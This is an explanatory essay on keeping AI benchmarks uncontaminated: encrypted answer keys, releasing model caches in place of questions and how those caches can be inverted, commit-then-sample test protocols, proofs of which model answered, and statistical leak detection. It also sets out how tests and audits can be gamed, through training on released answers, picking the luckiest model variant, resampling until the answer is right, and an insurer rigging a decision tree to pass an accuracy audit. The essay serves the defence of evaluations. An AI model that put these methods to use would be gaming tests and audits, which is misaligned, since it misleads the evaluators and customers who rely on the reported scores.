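Encryption protects answers while the key stays secret. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research along with encrypted answers, and released the answers about a week later. During that week anyone could attempt the questions, but reading the answers would have required breaking the encryption or stealing the key. They acknowledge that each question works only once. Judging the answers, which were proofs, also required human experts. According to *First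 Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers set no rules for that first round and graded nothing, because they treated it as an experiment to help design a formal benchmark.

*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark about computer architecture, tries to protect its answers for longer. Users must agree to conditions before they get access. The solutions are encrypted on disk, and the grading program decrypts them only in memory. But the program needs the key whenever it runs, so a determined user could probably extract the answers from a machine they control. The organizers also keep a set of questions that they never release, which is more reliable protection. To appear on the leaderboard, researchers must submit their model for testing on those questions.

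### Publishing internal states instead of questions

Al-Lawati and colleagues, who called for test data that models can use but not learn from, would hide the questions and publish the answers in plain text. Their method depends on how a language model processes text. For each token of a question, every layer computes two lists of numbers, called a key (unrelated to encryption keys) and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The model stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the question for every word it generates.

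Al-Lawati and colleagues propose running each question through a widely used "anchor" model and releasing the cache from every layer. They would also release one hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the question's last token just before the final layer. A model can use this data to write its answer without receiving the question as text.

They write *D* for the original test and φ(*D*) for the released version. The release is contamination-resistant for a model if the model can do the task from φ(*D*), and if training on φ(*D*) fails to improve its "generalized performance". They also require three properties:

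- **Irreversibility:** recovering the text from φ(*D*) is computationally difficult, or too expensive to do at scale.
- **Equivalence:** the model gives approximately the same output from φ(*D*) as from *D*.
- **Interoperability:** an evaluator can convert φ(*D*) into a form that a different model can use.

Models are hard to compare fairly because they use different internal numbers, so evaluators would have to translate the anchor's cache for each of the others. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence from a related technique that translation works best between models with similar designs. A model unlike the anchor might therefore score lower only because its translation was worse. They suggest checking for this by comparing scores on the original and encoded versions of existing tests.

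The method also can't be used for conversations or agent tasks, where each step changes what the model sees next, and it works only with transformers, the design behind most current language models. Storage is a smaller problem. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B, compared with perhaps 400 kilobytes as text, although compression could reduce the cache to 350 megabytes.

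### Recovering the hidden questions

Anyone who has the anchor model can recover the text from the released internal states, so for them the release is not irreversible in the cryptographic sense. These models process text from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Someone with the states can identify the first token by trying the whole vocabulary, then the second, and so on. For a question of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes at most a million trials. Guessing the whole question at once would mean searching 50,000²⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁹⁴.

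Al-Lawati and colleagues reply that internal states are "lossy", with many texts mapping to similar states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different states, even if only the last token's state is compared. Two states may be close together, but in practice the differences were large enough to recover the prompts. The paper's method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. A version that tried tokens in random order took over an hour.

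Their method needs the hidden states at every position. The last state identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave recovering the prompt from it efficiently to future work. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) applied a different search to GPT-2's states at every position and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. With their method, a wrong token produces states that visibly fail to match, so someone using it on a benchmark would know which questions they had recovered correctly.

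The proposed release contains only one hidden state, but it also includes the caches, which reveal the text too. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks on them. One tries to reverse the model's algebra, and it is broadly much less effective on models with newer attention designs, such as grouped-query attention. Another searches for text that produces a matching cache, and it doesn't depend on the design. Its strongest version recovered user prompts almost perfectly from four models with grouped-query attention, with similarity scores of at least 0.98 out of 1. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite the paper as showing that recovery is much less effective on the newer designs, which describes the first attack but not the second.

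The same attack failed completely when Luo and colleagues used the weights of an unrelated model. A benchmark maker could therefore keep the anchor's weights private. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest this for sensitive data, with a third party encoding the questions. But in their near-term plan, evaluators need the weights of both models to calculate the translation. Al-Lawati and colleagues also mention scrambling the cache with a method that Luo and colleagues developed. An evaluator would then need the secret to unscramble it, or a trusted party to do it for them, as with an encrypted answer key.

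Irreversibility also conflicts with equivalence. A model can usually repeat a question it has read, so if it behaves the same way when given the stored states, it can repeat the question from those too. Luo and colleagues found that prompting a model to repeat its input recovered much of the meaning, with an average similarity of 0.58, without exact matching. This attack can work even after compression has discarded part of the cache, a loss that would interfere with the matching attack.

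Models often repeat questions in their reasoning without being asked. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored only a hash of each prompt from an access-restricted benchmark, not the question text. A check before release still found 5,669 matches with the question text across 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. An honest evaluator who published a model's reasoning on a contamination-resistant test could expose the hidden questions in the same way.

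### Training on the published answers

A developer may not need the questions at all. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that training requires the full text, because the model has to compute hidden states for every token before it can learn from the answer. But the released cache already contains what the model needs from the question. Let *C* be the stored states for one question and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ the tokens of its published answer. A model with weights θ can compute

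loss(θ) = −∑ log *P*_θ(*y*ⱼ | *C*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the *n* answer tokens. This is the usual training loss for a question with a known answer, except that *C* stands in for the text. The developer has everything in the formula and can reduce the loss by ordinary gradient descent, holding *C* fixed. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Training that raises the probability to 0.9 brings the loss down to 0.11.

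The developer loses some of the training signal, because they can't adjust how the model reads the question. That matters little for cheating, since the evaluator will later give the model the same *C*, or a translation of it, and the model only has to learn what to write next. Al-Lawati and colleagues base their claim on how standard training works. An experiment with this kind of training would test their claim more directly.

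A dataset could meet their definition exactly and still allow this kind of cheating. The definition requires that training on φ(*D*) not improve the model's general performance, but the usual complaint about contamination is that it raises the test score without changing general performance. A developer could have a model memorize every answer in the release without violating the definition. To exclude that, the definition would have to require that training on φ(*D*) not raise the model's score on φ(*D*) itself.

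## Fixing the model before the test is drawn

A developer can tune a model to a test's questions even when the answers are hidden. The tester can prevent this by reversing the usual order and drawing the questions only after the developer has fixed the model. Both sides have secrets to keep until the test is over, and neither has much reason to trust the other, so outsiders need a way to check afterwards that both followed this order.

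### The protocol

The protocol below is a hypothetical example built from standard parts. It relies on commitments, which fix a secret without revealing it.

1. The developer publishes *c*₁ = Hash(*M*, *r*₁), where *M* is the model and *r*₁ is a long random string. *M* has to include everything that affects the answers: the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings and any tools.
2. The tester publishes *c*₂ = Hash(*G*, *k*, *r*₂), where *G* is the generator, *k* is a 256-bit secret and *r*₂ is another random string.
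3. At a time announced in advance, a source that neither side controls publishes a random value *B*. Public services called randomness beacons do this on a fixed schedule.
4. The tester computes the seed *s* = Hash(*c*₁, *c*₂, *k*, *B*) and runs *G* on it to produce the test.
5. The model answers the questions, and the tester publishes the answers and the score.
6. The tester reveals *G*, *k* and *r*₂. Anyone can now check them against *c*₂, recompute *s*, regenerate the test and grade it again.

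| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer commits to the model | Tuning to known items; swapping models, if someone can check which model answered | Training on the generator |
| The tester commits to the generator and secret | Changing the test to suit or sink a particular model after seeing its answers | A generator that favored one developer from the start |
| A public random value enters the seed | Choosing a favorable seed | Abandoning a disappointing run and starting again |
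| The tester opens the secrets | Altered questions and false grades | Help that reached the model during the run |

The seed must depend on both *k* and *B*. If it depended on *B* alone, everyone could compute it as soon as *B* appeared, and a developer with a copy of *G* could work out the answers while the test was running. If it depended on *k* alone, the tester could try many values in private and choose the one that gave a favored model its highest score. For a model that solves 60% of the generator's problems, the best of 1,000 tests with 500 questions each would on average give a score of about 67%. With *B* in the hash, the tester has to commit to *k* without knowing the resulting seed.

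Including *c*₁ makes the draw depend on a particular model. When several developers compete, the tester can hash all their commitments together so every model gets the same questions.

Collusion does less damage here than in an ordinary test. A tester who leaks *k* after *B* appears gives away the exact questions, but the developer can no longer change the model. The leak helps only if the answers can reach the model another way, for example through a web search tool. Leaking *G* before the developer commits is more serious, because the developer can then train on the generator. The tester could also write a generator that ignores most of the seed and picks from 1,000 problems the developer has already seen. Anyone who runs *G* on a few thousand other seeds after the opening will notice the repeated problems. A subtler bias, such as a preference for the kinds of puzzle one developer practiced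 on, would be harder to detect.

The protocol also can't force anyone to finish. A tester who dislikes the result can report a technical fault and never open *c*₂, and a developer can commit to 25 models and mention only the best. A public register that listed every commitment and counted unopened ones as failures would prevent most of this.

### Checking which model answered

A commitment fixes a model, but someone still has to show that the committed model produced the answers. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous answers. The entry was a version tuned for conversation, which Meta had labeled experimental. Meta released the weights of a different version, which later placed 32nd.

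If the weights are public, anyone can hash the files, compare the hash with the commitment and rerun the test. The rerun may still produce different text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that ordinary floating-point results change with the software, the batch size and the order of additions, and that one changed token alters everything after it.

When the weights are private, the developer usually has to run the model and supply evidence for the score. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifiable testing" to mean showing that a reported score comes from running the committed model on the declared test under an agreed procedure. In its comparison, cryptographic proofs give strong verification with moderate to high overhead, while trusted hardware has low overhead but gives limited verification and requires trust in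 the manufacturer.

Solberg's system, Sable, produces a full proof. It first replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding rule, so that the output is an exact function of the weights, the prompt and a sampling seed. The prover commits to the intermediate numbers of the computation, then answers checks at random points to show that they satisfy the model's equations. A false computation would pass with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰³. The verifier doesn't need the weights, but each proof reveals some information about them, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. Sable is therefore meant for open models. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes for comparison, also uses an integer version of the model, but its proofs are zero-knowledge, so they hide the weights.

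*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter approach that checks only a sample of the computation. The developer commits to the weights and to the value of every neuron during the run. The verifier picks an output neuron at random and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed it, then picks one of those neurons and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. The idea is that a different model would leave inconsistencies along most such paths.

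Trusted hardware provides a signature instead of a proof of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the computer's operator can't read or alter it, and the protection extends to the graphics processors. In a process called attestation, the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. If the measured software hashes the weights and compares the hash with *c*₁, the signature is evidence that the committed model is running.

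| Method | Model measured | Cost | Size of the evidence | Main weakness in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Leaks information about the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Checks a single output token by default |
| Path sampling | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run | 3.4 MB | Can miss small changes |
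| Trusted hardware | Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | Under 7% for the small model, near zero for the large one | A signed report | Depends on the chip maker |

The hardware figures come from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. That would be far too slow for a company that had to prove every reply to every customer, but a test has far fewer replies. Proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each, including the prompts, would take one graphics processor about 13 hours and cost about $32 at the rates Solberg gives. The proofs would fill 66 GiB, and a single processor core could check them in under three hours. Longer reasoning takes more time and money to prove. One sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, so 500 would take a little over two days.

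A bigger problem than cost is that the proof covers the integer version of the model, so a developer who sells the original would be certifying a slightly different product. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, another widely used benchmark. On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

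FlashProve handles a much larger model and could cover a multiple-choice test well. At its measured speed, 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one processor. But by default it proves only that one token, the answer, was the model's most likely continuation. An optional policy checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. The measured window of 1,024 tokens is also much too short for models that reason at length.

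Random sampling creates another loophole, because a developer who runs a private model sees the questions. The developer could get the right answer elsewhere, then rerun the committed model with different random numbers until it produces that answer. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A proof of the computation alone wouldn't reveal this, because every run is genuine. Sable's statement fixes the sampling seed as well as the model. In the protocol, the natural choice would be to derive the seed from *s*.

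*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that providers don't serve integer versions, and that FlashProve's proving time per processor is still 71 to 93 times the time an eight-processor server takes to read the prompt. Song's design checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation. At its default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the output tokens, and always pass. Song chose these thresholds to catch providers who save money by routing customers to a cheaper model, which introduces errors into nearly every sample, but they suit exams poorly. If the graded answer is one letter at the end of 2,000 tokens, replacing it changes 0.05% of the output. Tightening the threshold to 10% would multiply the proving work by 6.6 and still miss the change. Song explicitly excludes small changes to output tokens from the design's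 goals.

Path sampling has a similar gap. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge a run of Llama-2-7B by adjusting its internal values with gradient descent, and no forgery came close to passing any of about 3.5 million path checks. But checking a single path finds one altered neuron in a layer of *N* neurons with probability at most 1/*N*, and Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096. If changing one neuron were enough to fix each answer, a tester who checked one path for each of 500 answers would have at most an 11.5% chance of detecting any of the changes. Checking more paths raises that chance but makes the proofs larger. Anchuri and colleagues describe security against arbitrary cheating as partly an open problem, and their proofs also reveal parts of the model.

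When the tester has the weights but someone else runs the model, a fingerprint of the run may be enough to check that the model wasn't changed. *TOPLOC* records a compressed summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

For a large private model that reasons for thousands of tokens, trusted hardware currently looks the most practical. It runs the usual software at close to the usual speed, and it can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. However, the result depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and, as Song notes, on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing.

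### An audit in the wrong order

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an audit's commitments and proofs are sound but the provider sees the data before committing.

Some schemes certify a private model as accurate or fair. In the vulnerable version, the auditor sends the audit data, and the provider then commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it does well on those data. Customers can later demand a proof that each decision came from the certified model. All of these proofs can be valid even if the model is inaccurate or unfair on other data.

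Their running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer uses a decision tree, which sorts claims through a series of comparisons, such as whether the amount exceeds $5,000. The attack takes three steps:

1. Put the audit claims in the training data with their correct decisions.
2. For each audit claim and each of its features, add two near-copies, one with that feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. Label all of them "deny".
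3. Train an ordinary decision tree until every leaf contains only one kind of decision.

With 1,000 audit claims and 10 features, step 2 adds 20,000 records. The finished tree decides every audit claim correctly but denies almost all other claims. Luck and colleagues prove that it approves another claim only if all of that claim's features are within a tiny distance of a single audit claim's.

The insurer trained the model correctly, so proving that it did so wouldn't help. The dishonesty is all in the training data, which stay private. Comparing the training data with the audit data statistically wouldn't help either, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit claims until the averages match. Luck and colleagues prove that this defeats Welch's *t*-test, a standard check for a difference in means.

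The attacks covered six public datasets, with audit sets of 1,000 records (500 for the smallest). In the most extreme case, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. It did much worse than guessing on a two-way decision because this version of the attack gave the near-copies the wrong label. In the insurance version, run on employment records, the denial rate stayed near the honest rate on the audit data but approached 100% on fresh data.

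Fairness audits failed in the same way. The attacked models treated men and women almost identically on the audit data and almost as differently as possible elsewhere. A third attack, on privacy certificates, doesn't require the audit data. The provider duplicates the records of the people it wants to expose, which weakens the privacy guarantee because the guarantee limits each record's influence, not each person's.

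The extreme figures are for decision trees, which are easy to control in this way. On the employment data, a neural network averaged 88.82% on the audit set and 69.83% on held-out data. That 19-point gap would still mislead anyone who relied on the certificate, but Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary.

They also report that knowing a small part of the audit data can be enough. That can only be true when the gap between the model's true accuracy and the target score is modest. If the provider has seen a fraction *f* of the audit items and its model scores *a* on unseen ones, the expected audit score is at most *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*. To reach 95%, the provider must have seen about 93% of the items if the model's true accuracy is 30%, but only half if it is 90%.

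Of nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six don't specify the timing clearly but suggest using public datasets, which the provider can see in advance, as with an ordinary public benchmark.

Their remedy is to commit, then sample, then prove, which is the same order as in the protocol above. They also calculate how much the resulting certificate guarantees. Let *t* be the error rate the auditor wants, *n* the number of fresh items and δ a safety margin. The auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most *t* + δ. A model whose true error exceeds *t* + 2δ then passes with probability at most

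2*e*^(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 items and a margin of 2 points, this probability is 0.07%. If the target is 5% error, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7% and can be confident that the true error is at most 9%. A 500-question test needs a margin of 8.7 points to keep the probability at 0.1%, so small tests give only a loose bound on the true error, even with perfect cryptography.

The theorem covers fresh items from the same distribution. For a generated test, these are new problems from the same generator, so a model that has learned the generator's patterns passes without breaking any rule. The data behind a certificate also can't be reused, because the provider sees the items during the proof. Luck and colleagues therefore conclude that auditors must collect new data regularly, hide the items with further cryptography, or keep auditing on customers' queries.

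### Why a draw can't be reused

Suppose a developer has 25 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tries them all on the same 500 questions. Luck moves each score by a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points.

The highest of 25 independent scores averages 1.97 standard deviations, or 4.3 points, above the mean. The developer can therefore report about 64%, even though all the variants are equally good. On 500 new questions, the chosen variant would score 60% on average.

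Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the gain from picking the best one. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. A longer test also reduces the gain. With 10,000 questions and independent errors, picking the best of 25 variants adds only about 1 point.

Developers do select in this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which received different scores. The leaderboard's operators disputed several of the findings. Some of the 27 variants were surely better than others, so selecting among them would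 have brought real improvement as well as luck, but a score from the votes used for selection can't separate the two.

A developer who uses each score to plan the next attempt can do much more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competitions that accept answer sheets and return exact scores. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit a sheet of random guesses.
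2. If it scores below 50%, flip every answer on it.
3. Repeat many times, then answer each question by majority vote over all the sheets.

After flipping, a typical sheet is right on about 51.3% of the questions. Each sheet therefore carries a little information about the answer key, and the vote combines it. By a standard normal approximation, a developer who hasn't read any of the questions can score about 60% with 100 sheets and about 79% with 1,000.

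A tester can weaken this attack by adding a little random noise to every score, so that no score reveals much about any one item. Theorists call the general problem adaptive data analysis. An analyst asks a series of questions of the form "what fraction of the population has this property?", choosing each after seeing the earlier answers. A mechanism that holds only *n* random items from the population must answer them all accurately. Efficient mechanisms that add noise can accurately answer on the order of *n*² questions.

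That describes growth, and the number of questions also depends heavily on the accuracy required. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily et al., 2016) shows that answering *k* adaptive questions to within α takes about √*k*/α² items, ignoring constants and logarithms, so *n* items support about α⁴*n*² questions. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points, 10,000 items support roughly 600 questions, and 500 items support one or two. The general guarantee therefore gives almost no protection to a benchmark of ordinary size.

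Cryptography explains why nobody has found a much better general method. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard*, proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient mechanism can answer more than about *n*³ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², which matches what the noisy mechanisms achieve. Their attack works roughly as follows:

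1. Every item in the population carries its own secret encryption key. The mechanism receives *n* items with their keys, while the analyst knows all the keys.
2. The analyst asks questions in encrypted form, with one encrypted bit for each item in the population. The mechanism can read the bits for its own items, but the rest look random.
3. The mechanism therefore has to base its answers on its own items. The analyst chooses the bits using a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing leaked copies to their source, so that the answers gradually reveal which items the mechanism holds.
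4. The analyst asks about a property that those items have and most of the population lacks. The mechanism's answer is badly wrong.

A mechanism with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, and such mechanisms can answer exponentially many questions. In this setting, computational hardness therefore helps whoever is gaming the test. If one-way functions exist, a tester can generate endless fresh problems from a short seed, but has no efficient general method for continuing to reuse problems already drawn.

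Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, argue that these proofs give the analyst an unfair advantage. The analyst chooses the population and so already knows the right answer to every question, but someone who knew the answers would have little reason to ask. They split the adversary into a sampler, who chooses the population, and an analyst, who starts out knowing no more about it than the mechanism does. They prove the hardness result in this setting too, but they need public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than one-way functions. They also show that any attack with the structure of the known ones would imply public-key cryptography, so attacks of that kind cannot avoid the stronger assumption.

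Their objection is persuasive for science, where the analyst wants to learn about the population. It is weaker for AI tests, because a developer who has the generator may know the population completely and still want to submit queries to make the tester report a wrong number.

A better reason not to worry is that real benchmark questions don't contain encryption keys. The theorems rule out a method that is safe for every population and every series of questions, but a leaderboard needs much less than that. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. The error in the best score then grows only slowly with the number of submissions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to reused test sets. However,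 the final rankings used data the competitors couldn't query. Most competitors were also trying to build better models, whereas a company choosing among 27 variants for a product launch has different incentives.

### Tests that are used once

The safest policy is to retire each draw after one round. For a generated test, a new draw costs almost nothing. Expert questions are much more expensive, and a pool of 10,000 lasts for 20 rounds of 500. Trusted hardware could make the pool last longer by hiding the questions from the developer, but the developer could still select a model that scored well by luck, because that requires only the scores.

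ArxivRoll, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds single-use tests automatically. They took the idea from the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secure as long as its key is never reused. Every six months, a program collects recent papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and turns passages into questions in which the model must reorder shuffled text, fill a gap, or choose what comes next. Liang and colleagues keep the questions private until testing is over, then publish them so that others can repeat the evaluation.

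They used the results to estimate how far public benchmarks overstate models' abilities. One measure compares a model's standing on public benchmarks with its standing on the new questions. Another looks for uneven performance across subjects, which may come from training that favored certain benchmarks. Neither measure can establish cheating, because a model may be very good at school mathematics and mediocre at reordering paragraphs without having seen any test in advance.

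The private questions also come from public papers. A model that trained on last month's papers may have read the passages, and one with a search tool can look them up. To prevent training on the passages, the tester could record commitments to the models, wait, and use only papers that appear afterwards. Nobody can predict the text of these papers, so they would largely replace the public random value, although the tester would still need a random draw to avoid picking convenient passages. Developers could still practice, since anyone can turn older papers into the same three kinds of question.

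Using each set of questions only once makes progress harder to measure. If one model scores 62% in the spring and its successor scores 65% in the autumn, the autumn questions may have been easier. The tester can settle this by running the old model on the autumn questions too. The spring commitment also lets outsiders confirm that the developer has supplied the same old model and not a weaker one that would make the successor look better.

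## Detecting leaks by comparing published and withheld items

Most benchmarks stay in use for years, and their questions can reach a training set at any time. A test maker can't prevent every leak but can prepare to detect one. Before release, they flip a coin for each item to decide whether to publish it or keep it private. If a later model does clearly better on the published items than on the private ones, information about the published items has probably reached it.

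### Why the coin matters

A model with no exposure to the published items would give the same answers however the coins had landed. Every division of the items was equally likely, so an evaluator can work out how often a gap would arise by chance. The evaluator shuffles the labels "published" and "withheld" 999 times and counts the shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If there are 4, the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large without any exposure, is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

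This argument requires no assumptions about the model or the difficulty of the items, and like the score ceiling for randomized answers, it doesn't depend on computational hardness. Cryptography still has a small use, because a test maker who publishes a commitment to the withheld items at release can later prove that the split was made before the scores came in.

Many detectors work without such a split. They check how much probability a finished model assigns to the words of each test item, since models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on. Researchers call this membership inference. Some sentences are probable even if the model never trained on them, so the detector needs comparison texts that the model hasn't seen, and these may differ from the test items in other ways. WikiMIA, a popular collection for testing such detectors, compares Wikipedia text from before a cutoff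 date with text from after it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) trained a classifier that told the two groups apart with 85.5% accuracy without access to the model under test. A detector can therefore do well on WikiMIA by recognizing how old a text is.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that assembling a comparison group afterwards cannot fix this. The test is sound only if someone drew the published text at random from a set of candidates, independently of the model. The paper also warns that published text can influence other text in the training set. For example, a model may have been trained on a forum thread about a question but not on the question file. A gap between scores on the two halves would still show contamination, but it wouldn't prove that the developer trained on the test.

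### How many items it takes

Suppose a model scores 65% on the published half and would score 60% without exposure. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

items on each side. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The middle bracket adds up the variance of a single answer on each side, and 0.05 is the gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items.

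Few benchmarks are this large. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so splitting it would leave about 660 in each half, enough to detect a gap of about 7.4 points. Evaluators need somewhat fewer items if they use the answers of models that predate the test to adjust for difficulty.

A model has to memorize more than 5% of the published items to gain five points on them, because memorizing an item it could already solve doesn't raise its score. A model that solves 60% of the items without memorization has to memorize one published item in eight.

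Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a more general limit, which also covers audits that use word probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. It depends on three quantities:

- *m* is the number of items the auditor checks.
- α is the fraction of those items that the model saw in training.
- ρ measures how differently the model behaves on items it has seen. If an outcome *y* has probability *P*₀(*y*) on an unseen item and *P*₁(*y*) on a seen one, ρ² is the average of (*P*₁(*y*)/*P*₀(*y*) − 1)² over unseen items.

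The chance of detection depends on the product αρ√*m*. If training on an item leaves no trace in what the auditor measures, ρ is zero and no number of items will help. Shihab and colleagues prove that with a false-alarm risk of τ, no test can detect the exposure with probability above

τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

With 1,000 items, ρ = 0.5 and τ = 5%, any test would fail at least 79% of the time to detect a model that saw 2% of the items.

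In practice an auditor has some particular score, such as the average probability of an item's words. Let *e* be the difference between its average on seen and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation on unseen items. This *e* is never larger than ρ. The smallest fraction that the auditor can detect 80% of the time is about

α = 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

For *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 1,000, that is 16%. Checking 4,000 items would lower it to 8%.

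The formula gives nearly the same result as the sample-size calculation above. For a model that solves 60% of unseen items and every memorized one, *e* is 0.4/0.49, or 0.82. Because the withheld half is itself a limited sample, 1,470 items on each side count as only 735 in the formula. The smallest detectable fraction is then 11%, which would raise the published score by 4.5 points. This is slightly below the 5 points in the earlier calculation because the formula is for a one-sided test.

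### When the planning formula fails

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on small open models. They split collections of text at random, trained the models further on one half, and used the formula to choose how many items to check. In nine of twelve cases, a classifier given only the text could not usefully separate the halves, so the comparison was fair. In all nine, the chosen number of items should have given an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance ranged from 1% to 74%. The number was typically about 59% of what the audit needed.

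They suspect the bell-curve approximation behind the formula, which works poorly on small samples, but they haven't isolated the cause. In an earlier round, the formula had given a sample size of only 8 to 42 items, because the models had memorized the text so thoroughly that so few seemed enough. The 16% figure for 1,000 items is probably more reliable, provided the auditor knows *e*.

Simulating the planned test on known seen and unseen items worked better. This method gave no number in one of the nine cases and achieved detection rates of 78.5% to 92% in the other eight. But it needs examples that the model has certainly seen, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. Without them, the coin-flip comparison still controls false alarms, but the auditor can't tell how strongly a negative result counts as evidence against a leak.

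Detection also depends on the kind of leak. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues put four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions into the training data of a model with 160 million parameters. They compared the model's word probabilities on these questions with those on 200 they had held back. The difference was 1.01 standard deviations when the questions leaked word for word, 0.70 when they leaked as paraphrases, and 0.44 when the words were out of order. When only the answers leaked, it was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from no leak.

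### Planted markers

A test maker can also plant something in the test that a model could learn only from the test. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *The Secret Sharer* to measure how much private data a model memorizes. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small language model, then compared the probability the model gave that sentence with the probabilities it gave the same sentence with other numbers. The planted number was the most probable, at about 15 times the probability of the runner-up.

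The numbers that Carlini and colleagues could have planted, but didn't, play the part of the withheld items. A model that never saw the sentence has no reason to favor the planted number over the rest, so with nine random digits it would rank that number first about once in a billion times. They convert the rank into a measure called exposure,

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank),

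which is about 30 here, the highest possible value. How often a canary has to appear depends on the training method. With one method they tried on a larger model, nine occurrences were enough for them to extract the canary.

A canary string in a benchmark can work the same way if the test maker draws it at random. It shows that the model trained on text containing the string, but not whether the model learned any answers. Someone may copy the questions without the string, and a dishonest developer can delete it. A model can also pick up a well-known canary from web pages that discuss it. Many benchmarks have no canary, and Braun lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU among them.

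Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, spread the marker through the wording of every question, so that removing one line doesn't remove it:

1. A language model rewrites each question. Before it picks a token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random-looking half of the vocabulary, the "green" half, and the program makes green tokens more likely.
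2. The test maker publishes only the rewritten questions.
3. To check a model, an auditor feeds it these questions and records which token it considers most likely at each position.
4. The auditor uses the key to count how many of those predictions are green.

A model that never trained on the questions can't predict the green lists without the key, so about half of its predictions should be green. This part does rest on computational hardness, since the lists are only pseudorandom. A model that trained on the questions predicts green tokens slightly more often. In one case, 53% of 47,000 predictions were green, which is about 13 standard deviations above the expected half.

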